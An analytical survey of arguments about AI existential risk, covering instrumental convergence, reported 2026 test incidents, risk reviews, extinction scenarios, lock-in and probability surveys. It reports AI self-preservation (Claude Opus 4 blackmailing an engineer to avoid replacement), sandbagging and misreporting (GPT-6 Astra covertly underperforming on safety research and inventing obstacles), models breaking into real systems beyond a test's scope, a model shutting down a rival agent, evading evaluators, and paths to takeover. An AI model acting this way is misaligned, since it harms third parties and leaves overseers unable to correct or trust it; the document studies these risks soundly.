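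In the main reply, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argues that the thesis contains some important truth. He concedes that it often predicts nothing, because many options can't be ranked by how much power they give. A fortune and a seat in parliament, for example, each make possible things that the other doesn't. Tarsney argues that the thesis becomes more useful when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. If he is right, the thesis predicts more about systems that nobody has built yet than about those we can study now. However, his reply doesn't remove Thorstad's worry about scruples, since many people would find absolute power useful and still not want it.

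### Does an agent have reason to protect its goals?

Bostrom includes keeping one's goals unchanged in his list of convergent means. MIRI relies on this when it predicts that an AI would resist correction. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

An AI whose goal is to plant trees could switch to collecting stamps without violating instrumental rationality, which requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. After the switch, planting trees is no longer one of the AI's goals, so it can neglect them. It never fails to take the means required by a goal it has at the time.

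One reply, quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, is that developers will probably build AI that protects its goals whether or not rationality demands it. Such an AI would judge every future moment by the values it has today:

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

V₀ stands for today's values and each s for the state of the world at a later time. If the AI expects to plant 100 trees a year for ten years, switching to stamps would mean 1,000 fewer trees and no gain by today's values, so it won't switch. The commenter thinks we are likely to build such systems because humans are roughly like this, present AI seems to be a bit like this, and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AI that isn't.

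The reply is persuasive, but accepting it means giving up the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent would guard its goals. The remaining claim is a prediction about how AI systems will be designed, which designers could try to prove wrong. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* also points out that anyone who says power "promotes" a goal must explain what promotion is, and argues that the existing accounts of promotion don't support the dangerous form of the thesis.

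### Models that misbehave in tests

To support his view that language models understand morality, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer is weak evidence of how it will act, and developers have found some large gaps between models' answers and their behaviour.

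In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 had access to fictional emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it with another model and was having an affair. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, it resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the replacement was supposedly more capable and shared its values. Blackmail in that case fits poorly with instrumental convergence, because an AI that cared only about its goals should have accepted replacement by a better system with the same goals. The model may have been protecting itself for its own sake, or it may have been following a familiar plot suggested by the threat and the secret affair.

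In a more recent experiment, several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good evaluations. Claude Mythos 5 forcibly shut down a rival agent, as the Japanese technology site @IT reported in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. Models in these tests also hid bad behaviour from their evaluators. @IT stresses that Anthropic designed the conditions to bring out extreme behaviour.

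The obvious objection to both experiments is that their scenarios were scripted. A blackmail rate of 84% in one carefully arranged scenario is very weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in a real office. It does show that the model tested had no firm rule against blackmail.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra is harder to dismiss this way, because the problem first appeared in ordinary work. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI researchers noticed Astra adding unnecessary steps, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist when it worked on safety research. They then built a test with matched coding tasks, in which Astra met about 16% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task looked like research to make AI more capable and about 10% when it looked like safety research.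 Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half.

In most of the original sessions, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's automatic monitors missed the problem. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence of a strategy. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found these tasks suspicious and didn't want to refuse them openly. That would not be a plot to protect misaligned successors, but it would have a similar effect if companies relied on such a model for safety research.

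Another weakness of tests is that models can often recognise them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. The report's more than 100 contributors include both Kapoor and Kasirzadeh.

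OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is surprising, because a model might be expected to behave better when it knows people are watching. Still, models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models, though not for predicting how often any one of them would misbehave.

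### The break-ins of 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems while practising breaking into a simulated network. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection live, so the models didn't have to escape from anything. As is normal in such tests, Anthropic had left off the safeguards that come with its released products.

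The models reacted to this mistake in very different ways. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its intended target, which made the exercise impossible, and tried eight times to leave. When it couldn't, it looked for another way to finish and took control of a machine belonging to a real organisation. It considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1% of the passages in its reasoning. When asked afterwards, it said 79% of the time that the machine had been built for the exercise, and the rest of the time that it was a real machine included in the exercise.

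According to TechSpot, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that the system it had entered was probably real. An unreleased research model also compromised a company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was not part of the exercise. Mythos 5 published harmful software that reached 15 outside systems in about an hour.

Anthropic identified two recurring faults. One was biased reasoning, in which models ignored or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

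On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident in its own trial of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

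Anthropic searched for further cases by scanning about 481 million transcripts and having Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other incidents as serious as the original four. Four in 481 million is far lower than the institute's 21%, but it doesn't measure how often a model misbehaves when it has the opportunity, because most of those transcripts presumably offered none. The 21% is closer to that measure, though it comes from one model, without its usual safeguards, on a task that consisted of breaking into systems.

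Like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, these models sought access to complete an exercise. As far as these accounts show, none of them tried to gain lasting power, so their behaviour falls far short of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Opus 4.6 spent part of the test trying to leave, which makes it an especially poor example of an AI that tries to preserve itself.

### Agents or handlers?

The Los Angeles Times columnist and Melanie Mitchell blamed the people who ran the tests. Anthropic at first took a similar line, telling Congress in a letter that its incidents were the result of a misconfiguration and not evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and when the critic Nathan Calvin brought up the letter, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled it better. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company now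 attributes the incidents both to a failure of operational security and to the two faults in its models.

In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu, a 2024 Nobel laureate, argues that companies train their models to score well on crude measures, such as how many tasks they complete, and that this teaches them to cheat. He quotes reasoning in which OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control. He would like companies to build AI for narrower purposes, with more carefully chosen measures of success.

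One of these explanations concerns a model's opportunity to act and the other its willingness, so both can be true, although people often present them as rivals. The same error gave Opus 4.7 and the research model their opportunity, but only one of them stopped when it worked out what was going on. The handlers' conduct can't explain that difference unless it includes how they trained the models. The British test shows the distinction more clearly because the internet connection there was deliberate.

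Acemoglu's explanation is also closer to the pessimists' than he suggests. Training that rewards a proxy and produces behaviour nobody wanted is what they mean by misalignment. He disagrees with them about whether ordinary improvements in training will fix the problem, and the incidents can't show who is right.

### Safe because they are weak

METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has repeatedly examined Anthropic's claims about the risk from its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models' abilities were limited.

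By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". In its *Risk Report* (2026), it defends the new rating by arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, dangerous abilities that stay hidden), that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment has gone unnoticed, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

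Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but didn't remove anything.

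METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. If these models are safe because of their limited abilities, the argument for their safety gets weaker with each improvement, whereas good training might also keep their successors safe. According to its (2026) progress report, METR had already judged in June that AI agents inside the leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive for a minimal "rogue deployment", in which AI runs without its developer's permission.

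The models are also unlikely to stay weak for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) again agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

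### Predicting stronger systems from weaker ones

Even a very good test record gives less reassurance than people might expect. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, you can be fairly confident that it fails less than 0.3% of the time, because with a failure rate of 0.3% the chance of a perfect record would be only

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or 5%. A company that then used the model a million times could still see nearly 3,000 failures. This calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model can't tell them apart. It gives no figure at all for the next model.

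A better-behaved model can still be more dangerous. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz relays Anthropic's view that a model can be the best aligned so far and also have the most dangerous failures, because people give a more capable model harder jobs and less supervision. If a new model misbehaves half as often but does four times as much damage each time, the expected harm doubles.

Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, and treat the gradual erosion of human autonomy separately, as a systemic risk. They think governments face an "evidence dilemma" over AI. Acting early may commit governments to measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is especially difficult for loss of control, because conclusive evidence might come only once control has been lost.

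It would be easier to judge how future systems will behave if models changed predictably from one generation to the next. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own risk assessment that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. It also says that many of the behaviours seen in Opus 4.6 have changed considerably in later models, which suggests that developers can alter the tendencies they find. But Astra's poor work on safety research was new, and OpenAI did not find the same problem in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

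## Whether AI could kill everyone or make a loss irreversible

An AI system that tried to take control might fail, or might succeed and later lose control. To cause an existential catastrophe, it would have to kill everyone or do damage that nobody could ever repair. Europe recovered even from the Black Death, which killed between a third and half of its people.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

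Michael Vermeer, the security specialist who criticised extinction forecasts, works at RAND, a research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy in the cold war. In 2025 he published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and then tried to disprove it. Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. The collapse of society counted only if it led to everyone's death.

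Of the scenarios Vermeer's team considered, nuclear war came closest to being ruled out as a way for AI to kill everyone. The team thought some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. There are too few warheads to hit everybody or contaminate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. According to Gulf News, the team also concluded that AI couldn't cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present" because of the safeguards in command systems. Those safeguards could weaken if governments gave AI a role in nuclear decisions, but the argument from the number of warheads would still hold unless countries built many more.

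Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave

8,300,000,000 × 0.0001 = 830,000

survivors, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But the team thought engineered diseases could in principle kill nearly everyone they reached. The main obstacle would be reaching everyone, since some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening. The team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and couldn't rule it out, as The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports.

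The remaining route was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people would move, to the poles if necessary. But industry can make gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable quotes the team's conclusion that this was "a true extinction threat" and might disprove their hypothesis. The team added that it was unclear what AI would contribute, since a human organisation might do the same thing. Either the AI or the organisation would have to hide an enormous industrial effort until it was finished.

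In Vermeer's view, none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing human extinction;
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail. But they thought somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

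Surviving without people is probably the hardest requirement for an AI to meet today. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and repair crews, so an AI that killed most of its maintainers would probably stop working before it reached the last survivors. How long this will protect us depends on robotics. In a separate paper, RAND researchers raised the possibility that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. But Scripps News points out that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling humanoid robots, and they are nowhere near building one another. If robots could run a power station and a chip factory for several years without human help, RAND's study would be much less reassuring.

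Vermeer's team clearly rejected only the nuclear route, so a Los Angeles Times columnist went too far in taking the study to mean that extinction by AI probably should be ruled out. Vermeer wrote that it was "not absurd" to say AI could kill us all. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review of possible causes, similarly concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but nobody can rule it out.

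### Laboratories and air gaps

Eric Xing questions an earlier step, turning a design for a virus into an actual virus. In the CNN report carried by Scripps News, he compared this to building a Lego model without instructions. The order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right, and one misplaced piece can ruin it. If a good design were enough, he said, inventing drugs would be very easy. He also pointed out that blueprints for chemical weapons are openly available on the internet, yet the weapons are rare, which he credited to laws, police and controls on supplies.

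Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks an AI could get a human to do the laboratory work. Scientists already ask AI which experiments to run, so a much smarter system might trick one of them into making and releasing something deadly. Nate Soares suggested that an AI might instead use an automated laboratory. A deceived scientist or a robot would still have to get the experiments to work, which Xing described as hard now, but more intelligence might make it easier. Controls on supplies don't depend on how clever the design is, so they may be a more durable defence.

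Heidy Khlaaf made a similar point about nuclear facilities, which have no connection to the public internet. Her example was Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme and had to get in on a USB drive. The example also shows that this protection is limited, since the worm did get in. An AI facing such an "air gap" would have to persuade or deceive a person as well as break into a computer, without anyone raising the alarm.

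Like Benthall, Herbert Lin, who studies nuclear weapons policy at Stanford, thinks the danger comes from the weapons themselves, although he accepts that AI amplifies some of it. Vermeer's advice fits this view. He recommends fewer warheads, better pandemic surveillance and restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases.

### Control first, extinction later

Soares thinks these objections concern the wrong kind of AI. He worries about one that could start with almost nothing and end up with its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced, without needing to steal ours.

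The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of the danger, made a related complaint in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. RAND's team gave no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that human researchers had thought of. The group also argued that conquerors seldom need to kill everybody. In 1940, German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and a country of 9 million surrendered. The dead amounted to

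1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.00013

or about 0.013% of the population. An AI that had gained control in this way could take as long as it liked over the rest. It could order people to do its work, or simply pay them.

One commenter objected that the group had changed the subject from killing people to controlling them, and that it should have named a method RAND had missed. The group admits that its own scenarios are speculative and that calculation can neither prove nor disprove them. Still, an AI that had to kill everyone in secret, while governments could still switch it off, would face a far harder task than one that had disarmed those governments first.

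Vermeer's requirement that the AI aim at extinction is also open to question. It makes sense for a plague or a hidden chemical plant, but the runaway industry that MIRI fears, or the slower loss of income and land that Kulveit and colleagues describe, could kill everyone as a side effect. Humans have driven many species extinct without meaning to, often by taking over their habitats.

People are more adaptable than most animals, so a machine economy would have to spread very widely to leave no room for anyone. RAND's arguments about dispersal and adaptation therefore still have some force here, though they are weaker. Villagers on a remote island can hide from an epidemic for a year or two, but they can't do much about an industry that keeps growing for centuries and eventually expands onto the island.

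### Barriers that fail together

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki break the path to extinction into stages. AI sets off a harmful process, the process affects the real world, and the effects spread. Attempts to stop it then fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and people fail to survive or recover. Each stage needs its own evidence, because showing that AI could start a disaster doesn't show that nobody could stop it. The paper gives no probability for the whole sequence.

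They identify six barriers that would have to fail: alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention and recovery. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 got through containment, and arguably alignment too. But people intervened, and the attack did no damage that civilisation had to recover from. The incident therefore provides evidence about the early barriers but very little about the last ones.

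Whether the barriers would fail separately or together makes an enormous difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the six has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all six fail is

0.1⁶ = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that somebody builds an AI capable of defeating all six at once. The total becomes

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.01

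which is about 10,000 times higher. Xing and Vermeer examined particular obstacles and found them formidable. Soares expects a superintelligence to overcome all of them for the same reason, its superior intelligence, so he isn't much comforted by how many there are. Shared technology could also cause barriers to fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that if essential institutions all rely on the same models or infrastructure, their failures may no longer be independent.

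Researchers can partly test this. If separate monitoring systems still regularly caught models that had fooled their evaluators, that would strengthen the sceptics' case. A single model getting past its tests, its monitors and the people supervising it would strengthen Soares's. Evidence that AI could run experiments reliably in an unfamiliar laboratory would weaken Xing's objection, though the controls on supplies would remain.

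### Why tyrannies have ended

The Netherlands regained its freedom within five years of surrendering, because other countries defeated Germany. The bombing of Rotterdam shows how few deaths it can take to gain control of a country, but the country's later liberation shows that such a loss can be reversed. To make the loss permanent, an AI, or the people using it, would have to block every way that tyrannies have ended in the past.

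| Why the tyranny ended | Example | How AI might prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler died | Franco died in 1975, and Spain held free elections in 1977 | An AI could continue to enforce the ruler's wishes |
| People rebelled | Romania's army turned against Ceaușescu in 1989 | Automated soldiers would not change sides |
| Outsiders defeated it | The Allies defeated Nazi Germany in 1945 | A world government would have no outside enemies |
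| Its values drifted | Many Soviet officials had lost faith in communism by 1991 | AI officials could be restored from earlier copies |

In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these sources of change. Lock-in means that an arrangement of power, values or institutions has become practically impossible to reverse. In their view, AGI would make it possible to store a detailed record of many different sets of values and to build institutions that pursued them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their claim that the technology would allow this doesn't imply that anybody would choose to do it.

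A constitution written on paper leaves gaps, and later judges fill them with their own ideas. An AI that understood its founders' intentions in detail could keep applying them long after the founders died, even to cases they had never imagined. It could also compare itself with stored copies to check that its values had not changed.

A simple example shows how well this checking could work. Suppose a regime keeps nine copies of its founding values and compares them every day. Each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted since the last check, and the regime always restores whichever version most of the copies agree on. It loses the original only if at least five of the nine go wrong on the same day. There are 126 ways of choosing five copies from nine, so the daily chance is about

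126 × 0.001⁵ ≈ 0.00000000000013

Over a million years of daily checks, the chance of even one such failure is roughly 1 in 20,000. The regime could lower this chance by adding more copies, and could protect them from fires and earthquakes by keeping them far apart. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action would be likely to disrupt institutions like these.

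Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he later admitted that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". He still thought a society could remain stable for billions of years if enough of it were digital, because whoever wanted stability could undo any change by restoring an old copy. He added that a very advanced society might have less left to improve, which would make a government more willing to keep things as they were.

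### From ten years in power to the stars

*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) calls the opposing view persistence scepticism. On this view, the effects of anything short of extinction, including world wars, dictatorships and changes in values, eventually fade, and history carries on much as it would have done without them.

MacAskill and Assadi reject this view, and think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They offer this as a judgement, not a calculated result. In one of their examples, a dictator takes power for only ten years but uses that time to find a way to stay for another twenty. If AGI arrives during those twenty years, the dictator can use it to stay indefinitely. A dictatorship that looked temporary would then have decided the long-term future, even though no technology for permanent rule existed when it began.

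They also consider the settlement of space. A group that held a star system might be able to defend it against a much richer attacker, because targets are so hard to hit from light years away. The defenders could create protective clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If defence is much easier than attack, the first groups to settle each region might keep it for ever, along with their values and systems of government.

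This is speculative, because nobody has ever fought over a star system. The same advantage would protect free settlements from a tyrant. It therefore supports the idea of a permanently unfair division of space more than the idea of one regime ruling everything forever, unless that regime sent out its own settlers before anyone else could.

MacAskill and Assadi also point out an odd consequence of persistence scepticism. If only the end of civilisation has lasting effects, a misaligned AI that killed all humans but kept a civilisation going would have no lasting effect. People who think that outcome matters over the very long run must believe that something besides the end of civilisation can persist, such as the AI's values.

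### What could break a lock-in

Perfect copying also preserves mistakes. A dictator who wanted AI to enforce a particular set of values would first have to give it those values, and MIRI thinks nobody knows how to do this. An AI that had taken power for itself would have a similar problem whenever it built a successor. People who believe alignment is extremely difficult therefore have some reason to doubt that a lock-in would go as planned, although one that went wrong could still be a catastrophe for humanity.

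In today's AI systems, whatever acts as a goal is mixed up with everything else in billions of weights. This makes it hard for a regime to back up an AI's values separately while the AI continues to learn. The regime could freeze the whole system, but then the AI would learn nothing new. If the AI kept learning, its values might change. Finnveden and colleagues mention the extreme option of forbidding any reasoning that might change the AI's values, even if this ended progress in philosophy. That could also end much other progress, since deciding how to use a new technology safely often involves philosophical questions.

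A regime that stopped learning would be vulnerable to rivals, so a stable lock-in probably requires control of the whole world. Even then, rivals might emerge inside it. The AI systems running different regions could develop conflicting interests, or a group of officials might gain control of the system that compares the copies. The calculation about nine copies assumes that errors occur by chance and independently, so it doesn't cover an intelligent opponent who changes all nine at once.

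Natural disasters seem less threatening to such a regime. RAND's team thought humanity would be hard to eliminate because people are spread across the planet, and a government with copies of itself on every continent would have the same advantage. A volcanic eruption or solar storm would have to disable nearly all the copies before they could repair one another.

Predicting anything over millions of years is much harder. If a regime has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling each year, it will last for 1,000 years on average, which is far longer than most governments. Yet its chance of surviving for 10,000 years is only

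(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005

or about 0.005%. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need to reduce its annual risk to about 7 in 10 million. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so no historical record could show that any institution was that secure. Engineers understand digital storage well enough to estimate how long a copy would last, but nobody has a comparable theory of how a society of AI systems would behave.

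These timescales matter because Bostrom's definition refers to permanent loss. A worldwide dictatorship that lasted 10,000 years would be the worst political disaster in history. But if humanity could otherwise survive for a billion years, the dictatorship would take up only 0.001% of that time, and people might flourish afterwards. To make the loss permanent, a dictatorship would have to stay in power indefinitely, whereas extinction is irreversible once it happens.

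However, humanity could stay powerless even if no particular government lasted. Carlsmith's comparison with chimpanzees is useful here, since human empires have risen and fallen without returning any power to chimpanzees. If AI systems ran the world, one group of them might likewise overthrow another and leave humans just as powerless. This makes the permanent disempowerment of humanity more plausible than the permanent rule of any one dictator, though it would still require that AI keep its advantage and that no group of AI systems ever choose to share power with people.

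Evidence about how AI systems change over time could shift opinion on lock-in. If an AI kept the same goals through years of learning and passed them on intact to its successors, a very long lock-in would look much more feasible. If groups of AI systems left to run organisations repeatedly drifted from their instructions or split into factions, people who doubt that lock-in would last would have a better argument than the fate of past empires. The differences between successive Claude models don't settle this, because Anthropic was trying to change their behaviour. More alarming evidence would be a government that lost the support of nearly all its people and soldiers but stayed in power because its machines kept obeying it.

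## How likely the outcome is, and what the estimates are worth

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe run from practically zero to practically certain. Some are one person's judgement, and others come from surveys of AI researchers or from forecasting contests. The wording of the question also has a large effect on the answers.

### Personal estimates

Bostrom called his 2002 figure, at least 25% for all existential risks together, a subjective opinion. He described a direct and an indirect way to reach such a number. The direct way is to estimate the probability of each possible disaster and add them up. The indirect way is to reason from general facts about the world. For example, nobody has found any sign of other civilisations in space, possibly because civilisations tend to destroy themselves. Bostrom drew on both but published no calculation of the 25%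 figure. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a century at one in ten, also a judgement. Carlsmith, unusually, showed how he reached his estimate, by multiplying the probabilities he gave to six premises.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from other well-known people in the field: 99.9% from Roman Yampolskiy, more than 95% from Yudkowsky, more than 80% from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, 50% from Holden Karnofsky, 46% from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, 20% from Yoshua Bengio, 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei and 10 to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton. At the other end, Jerry Kaplan compared the risk to that of aliens landing tomorrow, and Prakash Narayanan put it at "literally zero" by 2050. People who think the question is silly rarely publish a number, so lists like this one overrepresent people who are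 worried.

These people were estimating different things. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Bengio gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Amodei's figure was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Neither phrase means that everyone dies, though people often report Amodei's figure that way. In 2023, Christiano put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%, but the chance of an AI takeover at only 22%. In September 2026 he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

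The time frame in Evan Hubinger's estimate became shorter as others repeated it. He wrote "within the next decade", and the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quoted him correctly, but the summary above the article changed this to "this decade", which ends about six years sooner. Shendruk (2026) argued in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the figure had no data behind it, but she also moved the deadline to 2030. Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

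### Asking thousands of researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, emailed 18,459 working addresses in October 2023 and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

Grace and her colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to Bostrom's definition. They randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question.

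| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median in the second row should be no higher than the one in the first, because losing control of an AI is only one way that AI advances could wipe people out. AI could also do so by helping a terrorist, for example. Yet the median for the narrower question was twice as high, probably because naming a specific cause made the outcome easier to imagine. This suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate and formed one in response to the question.

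The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. But between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance. In another question, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

The low response rate matters if worried people were keener to answer. In the most extreme case, nobody who ignored the email would have given 10% or more. The share of the whole group giving such an answer would then be between

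0.15 × 0.41 ≈ 0.06 and 0.15 × 0.51 ≈ 0.08

or 6 to 8%, instead of nearly half. The truth is very unlikely to be that low, but the survey can't rule it out. Audiences can certainly select themselves. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to an event about the subject at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the first question, and their mean was 50.5% before anyone had spoken.

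The format of the answer can affect estimates even more than the wording of the question. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave a median extinction risk from AI of about 5% when they answered in percentages, and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so their answers might vary less with the format, but nobody has shown how much less.

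The researchers also expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which now seems too long. Within three years OpenAI claimed to have solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. The Los Angeles Times reports that a mathematician working on the same problem has questioned the claim and essentially accused the company of plagiarism, which OpenAI denies. Opinion may also have shifted since 2023, when 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The questions and samples differ, so the size of any shift is uncertain.

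### A contest that changed few minds

Experts in AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to combine subject expertise with forecasting skill. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the institute's account of the results on AI, reports that it had 89 experts on various risks and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting political and economic events. From June to October they made forecasts and tried to persuade one another.

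Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to award a prize for it, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other forecasters would say. They hoped that the best way to do this was to look for the truth. They also offered prizes for good arguments.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of people within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter putting the chance of extinction at 0.25% or less and another quarter at 12% or more. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of argument and the offer of money for persuading others.

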